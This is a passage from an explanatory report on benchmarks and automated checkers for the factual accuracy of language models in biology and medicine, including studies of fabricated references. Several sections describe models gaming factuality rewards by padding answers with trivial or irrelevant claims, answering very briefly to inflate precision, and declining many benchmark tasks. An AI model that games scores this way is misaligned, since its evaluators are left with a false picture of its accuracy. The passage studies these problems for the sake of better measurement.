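This gap probably isn't due to knowledge alone. An ordinary gene symbol often abbreviates the full name, as CSK does for "C-terminal Src kinase," so a model may be able to guess the name from the symbol, which it can't do from a LOC number. Guessing may also explain why GPT-3.5 nearly matched GPT-5 on full names but fell far behind on chromosomes, which the symbol doesn't indicate. A better comparison would use genes that all have ordinary symbols but differ in how many papers mention them.

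SciHorizon-Gene tests for hallucination with questions whose answers are missing from the database. If a gene has no recorded synonym or chromosome, the correct choice is "no right answer." Larger and newer models were generally better at choosing it, and GPT-4o was the best overall. Most models did better on synonyms than on chromosomes. Counting "no right answer" as correct is debatable for the chromosome questions, because a real gene has a location whether or not the database lists it, so "not known" would be more accurate.

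Some questions have several correct answers, such as all the proteins related to a gene. On these questions, the answers the models chose were usually right, but the models left out many other correct ones. A text with no false claims can therefore still mislead by omission.

The last comparison was between answers written with and without relevant PubMed abstracts. On Gene Ontology questions, the models found fewer correct terms and produced more unsupported ones when given the abstracts. Part of this may come from the scoring, which counted any description that didn't match an official term as a hallucination, so a correct function described in slightly different words could have been marked wrong.

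### Invented bacteria

Münch, Safaei and colleagues, in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, asked 57 models about 200 bacteria that don't exist. They made up the names in four ways, with 50 names each:

- two English words, such as "Blue Apple"
- two Latin words, such as "Corpus magnum"
- a real genus with an invented species, such as "Escherichia phantasmus"
- an invented genus with a real species name, such as "Pseudobacterium coli"

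The models had to rate their knowledge of each bacterium as limited, intermediate or extensive. Two of the three versions of the question also allowed them to answer that they had no information. A refusal or "no information" earned 3 points, "limited" 2, "intermediate" 1 and "extensive" 0.

The best models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5% of cases, and the worst in about 65%. Leading models seem to have largely overcome this problem. This is consistent with Ye's finding that GPT-4.1 rarely invented pathways but often named real ones that didn't fit.

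However, the test measures how models rate their knowledge, not what they write. A model could rate its knowledge of "Escherichia phantasmus" as limited and still make up a description if a user asked for one. A model could also get full marks by denying knowledge of every bacterium. To guard against this, Münch and colleagues also asked about thousands of real species and compared the models' ratings with the number of Google results for each. A well-calibrated model should rate its knowledge of *E. coli* higher than its knowledge of a species that hardly anyone has written about.

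### Research tasks

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems can find and use information as well as recall facts. Its roughly 1,900 tasks include reading figures, searching databases and designing DNA experiments. People who had or were studying for biology PhDs wrote most of the literature questions. Each question had to be answerable from only one source, with no other source contradicting the answer, and went through several rounds of review.

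The test also includes a group of tasks with planted errors. In each, experts altered a laboratory procedure so that it would clearly fail, for example by changing a temperature. The model must identify the error from a description of the failed result. It may name only one error, so it cannot list every possible problem.

The best scores on Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* leaderboard vary widely between tasks:

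| Task | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fact in a clinical trial record | GPT-5.2 Pro | 93% |
| Find a fact in a research paper | GPT-5.2 Pro | 85% |
| Read a table supplied as an image | Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% |
| Find the right paper and read its table | GPT-5.2 Pro | 70% |
| Read a figure supplied as an image | GPT-5.2 | 66% |
| Find the right paper and read its figure | GPT-5.2 | 43% |
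| Find the error in a laboratory procedure | Gemini 3 Pro | 62% |
| Find a fact in a specialized database | Gemini 3 Pro | 45% |
| Work with DNA and protein sequences | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44% |
| Find a fact in a paper's supplementary files | GPT-5.2 Pro | 37% |

These models are from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones would probably do better. The differences between tasks are more informative than the scores. Models that could read a table well often failed when they had to find it first. Tools helped a great deal, mainly web search and the ability to run code. GPT-5.2 averaged 61% with them and 35% without. Databases remained difficult even with tools, which matters for anyone who plans to use a model to check facts.

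A low score can also mean that a model refused to answer. Inspect Evals' *LABBench2* page reports a later run of parts of the test on GPT-5.2, with results close to the originals. The model got only 4 of 14 DNA cloning tasks right, but it declined about 40% of them on biosecurity grounds. Leaving those out would raise its score from 29% to roughly 50%. Refusals should have their own category, because they don't show whether the model knew the answer.

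### How a good score can mislead

Contamination is a risk for any published test. GeneTuring's questions, answers and graded responses are all online, so a newer model may have seen them in training. This is a problem if the model learns the answers to the test questions but not the same kinds of facts about other genes. Learning from a database that SRC is on chromosome 20 isn't contamination, because the test is meant to measure that knowledge.

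Test designers can look for contamination by comparing scores on published and unpublished questions. When Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models in October 2026, the scores differed by an average of only 0.2 points, so there was no sign that publication had inflated them. That result covers only one test at one time. The firm has still moved toward secrecy, announcing that month that 60% of its main index now relies on tests with private questions or answers.

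Another defense is to ask about obscure details. Laurent and colleagues chose their database questions this way, and GPT-5.2 answered only 7% of them correctly without tools. For models with web access, designers also have to make sure a search can't simply turn up the answer.

Multiple-choice questions can inflate scores too. If each question has four options, a model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest will score about 62.5%. Models may also favor an option because of its position. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated each question with the correct answer in every possible position. Artificial Analysis describes another test, AA-Symmetry, which checks whether a model's choice stays the same when the options are reordered or reworded.

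Open-ended questions avoid the cues that multiple-choice options can give. LABBench2 uses open-ended questions where its predecessor, LAB-Bench, used multiple choice, and models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2. The tasks also became harder in other ways, so the format explains only part of the drop. Open-ended answers need a grader, often another language model, which can make mistakes.

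Randomly sampled questions can still be biased toward well-studied genes. GeneTuring drew its chromosome questions from a list of all human genes, but its disease questions came from a database of genes with known links to disease. Those genes tend to be better studied, so a model that scores well on them may do worse on other genes.

Perhaps the biggest limitation of these tests is that answering a short question is easier than writing an accurate paragraph. To answer a question, the model has to give one fact about a named gene, but to write a paragraph it has to choose the facts, connect them and state the conditions under which they hold. A paragraph also contains more claims that could be wrong. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true and the errors are independent, a paragraph of ten claims has about a 60% chance of containing no errors.

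Simple automatic scores don't measure the quality of a paragraph well. SciHorizon-Gene scores a summary of a gene's function by its fluency and its similarity to the database's summary. By this measure, BioMistral-7B, a small biomedical model that did poorly overall, beat GPT-5 by 37.5 to 35.7, but its summaries are unlikely to have been more accurate.

Correct information can even lower the similarity score. When GPT-4o described the gene SHOC2 with the help of abstracts, it added details that the abstracts supported, including a partner protein missing from the database's summary, and its score fell.

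SciConBench, a test from Princeton, comes closer to real scientific writing. AI agents search the web and write conclusions on more than 9,000 research questions, while the test's software blocks sources that contain the expert-written answers. The test scores the facts in each conclusion for accuracy and completeness. In the original study, the best agent scored 0.337 out of 1. Some of that shortfall may come from missing facts rather than false ones, and telling the two apart requires checking the text claim by claim.

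## Splitting text into claims and checking them against databases

To check a text claim by claim, a checker splits it into statements, rewrites each one so that it makes sense by itself, and compares it with a record. Suppose a model writes this paragraph about the gene CSK:

> CSK is a human kinase that floats mainly in the fluid of the cell. It directly activates c-Src by adding a phosphate to tyrosine 527, and in nerve cells it does so within seconds. Its gene is on chromosome 15. CSK is the conductor of the cell's orchestra.

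The last sentence is a metaphor that nobody can judge true or false, so the checker leaves it out. The rest contains six claims:

| Claim, with subject and species restored | Where to look | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Human CSK is a kinase. | UniProt | Supported |
| Human CSK is mainly in the fluid of the cell. | UniProt | Supported |
| Human CSK directly activates human SRC. | SIGNOR | Refuted |
| Human CSK adds a phosphate to human SRC at tyrosine 527. | UniProt | Refuted (it is 530) |
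| Human CSK acts on human SRC within seconds in nerve cells. | Papers, since these databases don't record speed | Not known so far |
| The human CSK gene is on chromosome 15. | NCBI's gene database | Supported |

Words such as "it" and "does so" are unclear once a sentence stands alone, so the checker has to replace them with what they refer to. It also has to carry over conditions, such as the word "human", which appears only in the first sentence of the paragraph but applies to every claim.

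Next, the checker matches each name to a database identifier, a code that belongs to one gene or protein in one species. "C-Src" is another name for the protein SRC, but the similar name "SRC-1" usually means NCOA1, an unrelated protein that helps hormones switch on genes. In UniProt, human SRC is P12931 and chicken SRC is P00523. A checker that opened the chicken entry by mistake would find tyrosine 527 there and mark the fourth claim as supported. (Papers on human cells often keep the chicken number by convention, so the most helpful response is to correct the number.)

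A program can look up gene names in a list of official symbols and known aliases, and flag any name that matches more than one gene for a person to resolve. Picking the most similar name is risky because different genes can have nearly identical names, such as BCL1 and BCL2.

Whether a database can refute the third claim, that CSK activates SRC, depends on how much detail it records. Many interaction databases record only that two proteins bind or work together. An entry linking CSK and SRC is correct, but it is consistent with either activation or inhibition, so a program that looks only for both names in one entry would mark the false claim as supported. A record that CSK phosphorylates SRC shows which protein acts on the other, but not whether it activates or inhibits it. SIGNOR also records the effect, so an entry stating that CSK inhibits SRC refutes the claim.

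### How finely to split

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) defines a verifiable claim as a single event or state with the details, such as time and place, that identify it. The paper's tool, VeriScore, has a language model read each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that the model can replace pronouns with what they refer to. The tool skips opinions, advice and fiction. Human raters preferred its claims to those of an earlier tool, SAFE, in 93% of comparisons.

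SAFE often split text too finely. It split a description of Longwood House as one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world into four claims, the first of which was that Longwood House is a place. Splitting this way lets one fact count several times, and it can also lose the connection between facts. For example, given the sentence "Losing CSK makes SRC more active, which causes the tumor to spread," a checker might confirm that SRC is more active and that the tumor has spread, but it would also need to check that one caused the other.

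Claims that include conditions are harder to check. If a checker treats "CSK inhibits SRC at the cell membrane" as a single unit, a wrong location makes the whole claim wrong. If it drops the location, it may approve a claim that is too broad. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores the core of a claim as a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches each condition as a separate label. In this example, the core is "CSK, inhibits, SRC" and the label is "location: cell membrane." The core and each label count as one unit each, so this claim scores one half if only the location is wrong.

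In a test on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores were slightly closer to human scores than VeriScore's were. With the main model tested, the average error was 0.082 for TriQua and 0.090 for VeriScore.

Storing conditions separately is useful in biology because it shows which part of a claim failed, but partial credit is less suitable. "CSK activates SRC at the cell membrane" could earn half a point for the location, even though CSK inhibits SRC and the location is no use to a reader who believes the opposite. Similarly, "the drug shrinks tumors in people" isn't half right if the drug has only worked in mice. A safer approach is to give the whole claim one verdict and use the labels to show which part failed.

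### GeneAgent, an automated checker

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GeneAgent*, automated this kind of checking for gene sets, which are lists of genes that seem to act together, for example because they all become more active in a tumor. Biologists want to know what process the genes have in common. GeneAgent answers in four stages:

1. Generation: GPT-4 proposes a name for the process and writes several paragraphs about what the genes do.
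2. Self-verification: GeneAgent turns the name into claims, such as that six listed genes take part in a certain type of signaling. It queries databases with the gene names, compares each claim with the results, and marks the claim as supported, partially supported or refuted.
3. Modification: GeneAgent keeps or revises the name and adjusts the paragraphs to match. It then verifies the paragraphs in the same way and checks the name a second time.
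4. Summarization: GeneAgent uses the second set of verdicts to write the final name and paragraphs.

Despite its name, "self-verification" is a support check rather than a consistency check, because the evidence comes from outside the model. But GPT-4 both writes the text and interprets the evidence, so it could misinterpret a record just as it got the gene wrong.

GeneAgent reaches 18 databases through four interfaces. The first, g:Profiler, tests whether a list of genes overlaps with known groups, and covers eight databases, including the Gene Ontology (GO), KEGG and Reactome. The second, Enrichr, runs a similar test on four collections of pathways and other gene groups. The third gives access to NCBI's gene database and PubMed. Wang and colleagues built the fourth, which covers diseases, protein interactions, protein complexes and domains (the working parts of a protein). KEGG and Reactome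 are available through both g:Profiler and Enrichr, so when the two tools agree, their results may come from the same record.

Wang and colleagues tested GeneAgent on 1,106 gene sets with accepted names, 1,000 of them from GO. To keep GeneAgent from looking up the answers, they switched off g:Profiler for the GO sets and one Enrichr collection for another 56 sets that came from the same source as that collection.

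Masking can make a large difference to the result. One gene set, in GO, is named "regulation of protein oligomerization" (control over how proteins join into small groups). G:Profiler returned exactly that name, while GeneAgent, without access to g:Profiler, produced "protein sorting and lipid transport." Masking may not remove every hint, because another database can list much the same genes under a similar name.

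GeneAgent's names were slightly better than those GPT-4 produced without the databases. On the GO sets, GeneAgent's average similarity to the accepted name was 0.705, compared with 0.689 for GPT-4, where 1 is a perfect match. GeneAgent matched the accepted name perfectly for 15 of the 1,106 sets, and GPT-4 did so for three.

GeneAgent produced 15,903 claims. It marked 84% as supported, 8% as refuted and 1% as partially supported, and gave no clear decision on the other 7%. It couldn't check 55 claims because they contained no gene names to look up. Claims without full support appeared in 794 gene sets, and GeneAgent revised its text for 703 of them.

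The team reviewed GeneAgent's verdicts on 132 claims from ten gene sets by hand and judged 122 of the verdicts (92%) to be correct. The reviewers only had to decide whether each verdict followed from the evidence GeneAgent had retrieved, not whether that evidence was right or whether a better source would have contradicted it. The 92% therefore measures how well GeneAgent interpreted its records, and the share of verdicts that are true of the organism could be lower. The sample was also small and not very typical, since GeneAgent had refuted 21% of these claims, compared with 8% overall.

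Wang and colleagues found two main types of failure among the cases where GeneAgent's final name was far from the accepted one. In some, GeneAgent rejected a correct name because its databases covered too little and it treated a missing record as evidence against the claim. In others, it approved a wrong name because it consulted a database that didn't suit the claim. Using an undirected database to check whether CSK activates SRC would be a mistake of the second type. Adding databases should reduce wrong rejections but could increase wrong approvals, because each new database is another chance to find an entry that seems to match.

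GeneAgent's claims about process names are also fairly easy to support because they use phrases such as "involved in" and "related to," which apply equally to a protein that blocks a process and one that promotes it.

The system ran on a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, which is far weaker than current models. A newer model would probably choose databases better and misread them less often. But no model can read the direction of an effect from a database that doesn't record it.

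Even a perfect score on a support check is weak evidence that the biology is correct. *BIOGEN* (Hossain, Shoeibi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses PubMed and UniProt to interpret groups of bacterial genes. It reports a hallucination rate of zero, compared with 10% for a language model working alone. The system's checks compare the text with the records it retrieved, so a rate of zero means that the text stayed within its sources. The system also labels about a third of the interpretations in each run "high confidence" because they score higher than the rest, and it would do so even if all of them were poor.

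### Turning verdicts into a score

The simplest summary of a checked text is its precision, the share of its claims that the evidence supports. The CSK paragraph has three supported claims out of six, so its precision is 0.5.

Refuted and unsettled claims lower precision equally, although only two claims in the paragraph are known to be false. When Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with web search results, the results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted fewer than 3%. Nearly all the rest were unsettled because the results didn't cover some part of the claim. VeriScore puts contradicted and unsettled claims into one category, "unsupported," so a precision of 0.55 doesn't mean that 45% of the claims are false.

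Precision also favors short answers, since a model can score 1.0 by writing one safe sentence. VeriScore therefore combines precision with a measure of how much the text contains. If a text has *C* claims, of which the evidence supports *S*, then:

- precision = *S*/*C*
- recall = *S*/*K*, with a maximum of 1
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*K* is the number of supported claims needed for a recall of 1. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the answers from all the models they compared. If a text contains 12 claims, 9 of them supported, and *K* is 15, its precision is 9/12 = 0.75, its recall is 9/15 = 0.60, and its F1@K is 0.67.

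"Recall" usually means the share of relevant facts that a text includes, but here it only counts supported claims. A text could have perfect recall with 15 minor facts about CSK and no mention of SRC.

The score also depends on which other models are in the comparison. If adding several models that write briefly lowered *K* to 9, the same text would have a recall of 1 and an F1@K of 0.86. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that changing the set of models could change F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers, so they fixed *K* in their main comparison.

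The choice of evidence can matter even more. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies from one model against Wikipedia instead of web search results, average precision fell from 0.35 to 0.14 because Wikipedia contained less of what the biographies described. For the same reason, a paragraph about a little-studied gene will score lower against UniProt than against the full literature, whether or not it is true.

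Amatya and colleagues also had two people label 300 claims by hand. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so an "unsupported" verdict is best treated as a reason to check the claim further.

### Does training on scientific text help?

Developers sometimes train a general model further on scientific papers, hoping to make it more accurate about science. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works. They had 18 models write 200-word paragraphs on 2,500 concepts from five broad fields, including the life sciences, and compared each science-trained model with the general model it came from.

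The science-trained models did slightly worse overall than the general ones. When the researchers checked each paragraph against a survey paper on the topic, the median score was 0.632 for science-trained models and 0.667 for general ones. The team ran VeriScore on only eight models, and the medians were 0.600 and 0.647, respectively. The science-trained models also sounded slightly more confident.

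The effect differed between model families. In the survey-paper check, average scores fell by 5 to 7 percentage points in all four pairs based on Alibaba's Qwen models, but changed by about 2 points or less in the three pairs based on Meta's Llama models. One science-trained model, OpenScholar, did better than its general counterpart on VeriScore, probably because it can look up papers.

These results are decent evidence that extra scientific training doesn't reliably make a model more factual, and they agree with SciHorizon-Gene, where biomedical models did no better than general ones. They are weaker evidence that such training causes hallucinations, because the developers used different data and methods, and the study can't show which of these lowered the scores. A specialized model may also include true details that a survey paper leaves out, and the check would count those details against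 it.

The automatic checkers were not very accurate either. VeriScore agreed with human judgments on 69% of claims, and the survey-paper method agreed on 61%. Two human annotators agreed only 72% of the time, and for almost a quarter of the claims they disagreed about whether there was a scientific claim to check.

### Raising the score without adding accuracy

A model can improve its score by padding its answer. Suppose the text with 12 claims gains six more that are true but trivial, such as "CSK is a protein" and "Proteins consist of amino acids." The text still has the same three unsupported claims, but 15 of its 18 claims are now supported. With *K* still at 15, precision rises from 0.75 to 0.83, recall from 0.60 to 1, and F1@K from 0.67 to 0.91.

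Padding is especially concerning when developers use a factuality score as a reward in training, because the model learns to do whatever raises the score. Amatya and colleagues reproduced five published methods for training models to be more factual and compared them on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. None produced a substantial improvement.

The researchers also found that VeriScore gave credit for several kinds of worthless content:

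- Empty claims: a list of a singer's releases yielded bare song titles, and VeriScore marked them as supported claims.
- Repeated claims: a biography earned credit twice for calling the same woman a community leader.
- Irrelevant claims: biographies contained true statements about something other than their subject.

In one case, a model had to write about the garden designer Diego Suarez. It wrote that it had no information about him, explained in general terms what garden designers do, and received a factuality reward of 0.93 out of 1.

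When Amatya and colleagues stopped giving credit for irrelevant claims, the precision of models that gave long answers fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a set of more varied requests. The true effect is probably smaller, because a language model decided which claims were irrelevant, and human reviewers confirmed only 55% of the removals on which they agreed with each other.

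The study shows that padding can raise a model's reward, but not that training made the models pad more. Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of the biographies from the model trained on the reward that such claims raised most directly. For the other models that wrote at length, the figure was as high as 46%. The training run was only about a tenth as long as the original, and a longer run might have had more effect.

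Scores can also reward very short answers. One of the trained models answered requests for biographies with a few words, averaging 0.4 supported claims per answer. It had the highest precision in the comparison but by far the lowest F1@K.

Some padding is easy to remove. *DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024), a biomedical test, deletes repeated sentences before splitting an answer into claims, and leaves out replies such as "I don't know." Deleting identical sentences doesn't catch a claim repeated in different words, but matching names to database identifiers can help. "CSK inhibits SRC" and "C-terminal Src kinase switches off c-Src" then become the same claim, which the checker can count once.

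Identifying irrelevant claims requires a separate judgment about what the user asked for. Reporting the number of claims and abstentions next to the score also helps readers see whether a model did well by writing very little.

### Should some errors count more?

Precision gives every claim the same weight, but some errors do more damage than others. In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) propose giving more weight to errors about concepts that are connected to many others. They reason that a mistake about a central protein can spread into every conclusion that depends on it.

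The SCHEMA system tests AI agents on biomedical questions. It first builds a graph that links concepts, such as proteins and diseases, by the relations reported between them. It then extracts the claims an agent makes while working toward an answer. A language model judges each claim, which receives a severity of 0 if the evidence supports it, 0.5 if the evidence doesn't settle it, and 1 if the evidence refutes it.

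The weight of a claim depends on *d*, the number of links its concept has in the graph:

*w* = 1 + log(1 + *d*)

A claim whose concept isn't in the graph has a weight of 1. SCHEMA calculates the overall severity as the weighted average of the claims' severities.

Suppose an agent makes two claims, one about a protein with 99 links and one about a protein with a single link. Using natural logarithms, the weights are about 5.6 and 1.7. The overall severity is 5.6/7.3 = 0.77 if only the claim about the well-connected protein is false, and 0.23 if only the other claim is false. Without weights, it would be 0.5 in both cases. The logarithm keeps very well-connected concepts from dominating the score. In this example, the first protein has 99 times as many links as the second but only about 3.3 times the weight.

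Feng and colleagues tested ten models and found that the accuracy of a model's final answers was only weakly related to the severity of the errors in its reasoning. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini both answered about 59% of the protein questions correctly, but their weighted error severities were 0.36 and 0.27, respectively. The researchers conclude that models often reach correct answers through false reasoning steps.

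An agent can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. For example, it might reason that CSK activates SRC and that activating SRC slows growth, then correctly conclude that CSK slows growth because the two errors cancel out. The severity scores may not show how often this happens, because by default SCHEMA calculates severity only for attempts that ended in a wrong answer. If the published scores used that setting, they show that models with similar accuracy differ in how badly they reason when they fail, but they don't directly measure the reasoning behind correct answers.

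The weights can also change which model looks best. On the protein questions, Grok-4.1-Fast's severity was the second-lowest of the ten models before weighting and the second-highest after. So it matters whether the weights reflect real harm, and there are reasons to doubt that they do.

The number of links partly measures how much scientists have studied a concept. Many readers would notice an error about a famous protein such as SRC, while an error about an obscure gene could go unnoticed for years. The weight also depends only on the concept, not on what the claim says about it. The false claim that CSK activates SRC would get no more weight than a wrong chromosome number for CSK if SCHEMA matched both claims to CSK.

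Feng and colleagues also measured the consequences of errors more directly. They took 141 failed attempts by one agent, corrected false statements in its reasoning, and let it continue. The agent then reached the correct answer in 65 cases. Corrections about rare concepts almost never worked, while those about common concepts worked much more often. The researchers take this as a sign that errors about rare concepts are harder to repair, but it could also mean that those errors weren't why the answers were wrong. Neither explanation establishes that the number of links predicts how much damage an error does.

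An alternative is to base the weights on the question. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) introduces GAMUT, a test that sorts the points a good answer should cover into three levels of importance. An answer that covers only the most important level gets roughly a passing score. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) also proposes scores that account for importance.

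GAMUT also penalizes a false statement more than an omission. Suppose an answer should cover ten equally important points. It gets six right and two partly right, leaves one out and contradicts one. If each partly right point adds 0.5 and each contradiction subtracts 1, the score is (6 + 1 − 1)/10 = 0.6. Leaving out the contradicted point would have raised the score to 0.7. F1@K can't make this distinction, because it only counts the claims that a text contains.

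Even these weights can't fully reflect harm, which depends on what the reader does with the text. A wrong chromosome number hardly matters to someone developing a drug that acts on SRC, but it could ruin a genetic test. For important decisions, it's probably best for someone who knows the text's purpose to mark the essential claims before the check begins. The text shouldn't pass if the evidence refutes any of those claims, however high its average score.

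## Checking citations and the published literature

Databases record few conditions and lag behind new research, so a checker has to take many claims to the published papers. AI-written text often comes with references, which seem to make this easier. There are four things to check about a reference:

1. Does the cited paper exist?
2. Are its title, authors, journal, year and identifier right?
3. Does it support the sentence that cites it?
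4. Does the wider literature agree?

To save work, a checker can first confirm that the cited paper exists and that its details match the citation, then check whether it supports the sentence, and finally check whether other researchers agree. A script can do the first check in seconds. For the second, someone has to read the paper, and for the third, they have to read many more.

A claim can pass the first three checks and still be false. Suppose a model writes that the hormone betatrophin makes insulin-producing cells multiply in mice, and cites Yi, Park and Melton's 2013 paper *Betatrophin*. The paper exists, the reference is accurate, and the paper reports that result. But in 2014 Gusarova and colleagues published *ANGPTL8/Betatrophin Does Not Control Pancreatic Beta Cell Expansion*, in which extra betatrophin had no such effect. Yi, Park and Melton retracted their paper at the end of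 2016. In the two years between, a checker could have found the problem only by searching for other experiments, because the paper had not yet been retracted.

### References that don't exist

In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on immune tissue around the aging brain. According to 李 and 梅 (2026), in the Chinese news article *谁的锅？*, the authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed numbers into formatted references and hadn't checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references matched nothing in public databases. The authors apparently started with the right numbers, so looking them up in PubMed would have produced the correct references.

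Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, measured how often models invent references. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it. The models had to give a title, authors, journal, year and either a PubMed number or a DOI, which is a permanent code for a publication. They had no web search. The researchers then looked for each title in four indexes of scientific papers and sorted the 24,518 responses into four groups:

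| Result | Meaning | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | The title matches no paper in the four indexes | 55.4% |
| Verifiable | The title is real, and an identifier leads to that paper | 30.9% |
| Partial match | The title is real, but no identifier leads to that paper | 12.0% |
| Declined | The model did not supply a reference | 1.7% |

The share of responses with a fabricated reference ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. The total includes refusals, and Claude Opus 4.8 declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Of the references it did supply, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, fabricated 13.0%.

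The study counted a reference as real if the paper existed, whether or not it suited the passage, so it doesn't show how often the references would have supported the text. The task may also be harder than ordinary use, because in 50 of the 69 passages the removed reference was itself a fabrication that had been published, and for some of those passages there may be no suitable paper.

The models almost never reproduced these published fabrications. They generated new fake references, so a list of known ones would be of little use to a checker.

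### How many reach published papers

Topaz also led an audit of references in published papers, reported in a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. The team scanned nearly 2.5 million papers dated January 2023 to February 2026 from PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text articles. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 cited a work that didn't exist, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The team found 4,046 fabricated references among the 97.1 million it checked, as The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports.

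CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes the method. Software retrieved the record for each reference's identifier and compared it with the details printed in the paper. If they didn't match, and several filters hadn't ruled the discrepancy harmless, the software searched four indexes for the reference. It counted a reference found in none of them as fabricated, and one that existed but had the wrong identifier as an ordinary error. The software's precision was 91%, so about one in eleven of its warnings was wrong.

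According to Practical Neurology, the team left out references without a PubMed number and didn't estimate how many fabrications the software missed. The team also couldn't establish what caused the fabrications. Possible causes include careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research papers.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, reported a much higher figure for the same archive. Some real references don't match any entry in an index, for example because of a garbled title, so they measured how common such mismatches were before chatbots and treated any later increase as a sign of fabrication. By August 2025 the increase had reached 0.27% of references in a sample from PubMed Central, and 0.21% in bioRxiv, an archive of biology preprints (papers posted before peer review).

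A rate of 0.27% is one reference in 370, while the *Lancet* figures work out to one in 24,000. Part of the gap arises because the *Lancet* audit averages over more than three years, including a period when fabrications were rare. The rest probably comes mostly from references without PubMed numbers and fabrications that the software missed. The *Lancet* count is therefore best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' method is better suited to estimating a total, but it can't identify which references are fake, and something other than AI could have caused part of the increase.

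Most affected papers contained only a few unmatched references among many real ones, so spot checks are unreliable. If 2 of the 50 references in a paper are fake, someone who checks five at random will miss both about 80% of the time. Peer reviewers don't reliably catch them either. When Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there.

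### Whether fabrication is declining

By late 2026, there was good evidence that the best models fabricated fewer references than their predecessors. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, gave the same prompts to recent models and found that GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely cited fake works, though some models still fabricated references. They classified the 2023 finding as "expired," meaning that by September 2026 the trend across 20 models had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less.

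This seems to conflict with the study of 26 models, in which fabricated references made up 35.3% of all responses, including refusals, from the five models released in 2026. But the newest of those models dates from May, and Queen and Zou included models from as late as September. The tasks also differ, since a model writing a literature review can choose which papers to mention, and may keep to famous ones, while a model filling a gap in someone else's paragraph needs a paper on one narrow point.

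Better models may not reduce the number of fabrications in print, because papers come out months after their authors write them, more authors now use AI, and some use weak models. Fabrication rates were still rising at the end of both Zhao and colleagues' data (August 2025) and the *Lancet* audit (February 2026).

### Getting the details right

A reference to a real paper can still be wrong in its details, usually in the list of authors. Among the verifiable references in the study of 26 models, the journal was correct in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list in only 51.7%. The models typically gave the right first author and made up the rest.

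Models that are equally good at naming real papers can differ greatly in how often they name the authors correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both produced verifiable references about 77% of the time, but Opus named the authors correctly in 78.7% of those references and Sonnet in 28.7%. Opus had the best overall result of any model, but it got every detail right in only 54.6% of its responses.

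A reference can also have a real identifier that belongs to a different paper. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. A script that only checked whether the number existed would have missed the error. The script has to retrieve the record and compare its title with the one in the text. If they match, it's safest to replace the whole reference with the database's version instead of correcting it field by field.

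Automatic checkers do well in tests, but when few references are fake, even a low error rate can make most warnings false alarms. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports on a test with 2,500 fake references and 3,586 real ones. A tool called CiteAudit caught every fake but wrongly flagged 167 real references, or 4.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 caught about 91% of the fakes and flagged no real ones. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 27 of every 10,000 references in PubMed Central are fake. At that rate, and with the error rates from the test, CiteAudit would raise about 490 warnings per 10,000 references, and only 27 would be right. GPT-5.2 would miss two or three fakes but raise few or no false alarms. The test used papers from AI conferences, so results on biology papers could differ.

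Asking several models for the same reference is a rougher check than looking it up in an index, which takes almost no effort. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited ten models in four academic fields and found that the share of real citations rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models gave the same one. Different models seldom invent the same paper.

Google Scholar can list a paper that doesn't exist if several other papers cite it. Tay, a librarian, calls these entries "ghost references" in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, and some appear to be older than chatbots. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so their method could accept a fake reference that had been widely copied. A checker should look for the paper itself on the publisher's site or in PubMed, not just for mentions of it.

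Research tools that search first and then cite what they find largely avoid fabricating references, because they copy each one from an existing record. Tay notes that early tools of this kind, such as Elicit and Scopus AI, didn't fabricate references, although they could repeat mistakes in the records.

### Whether the paper supports the sentence

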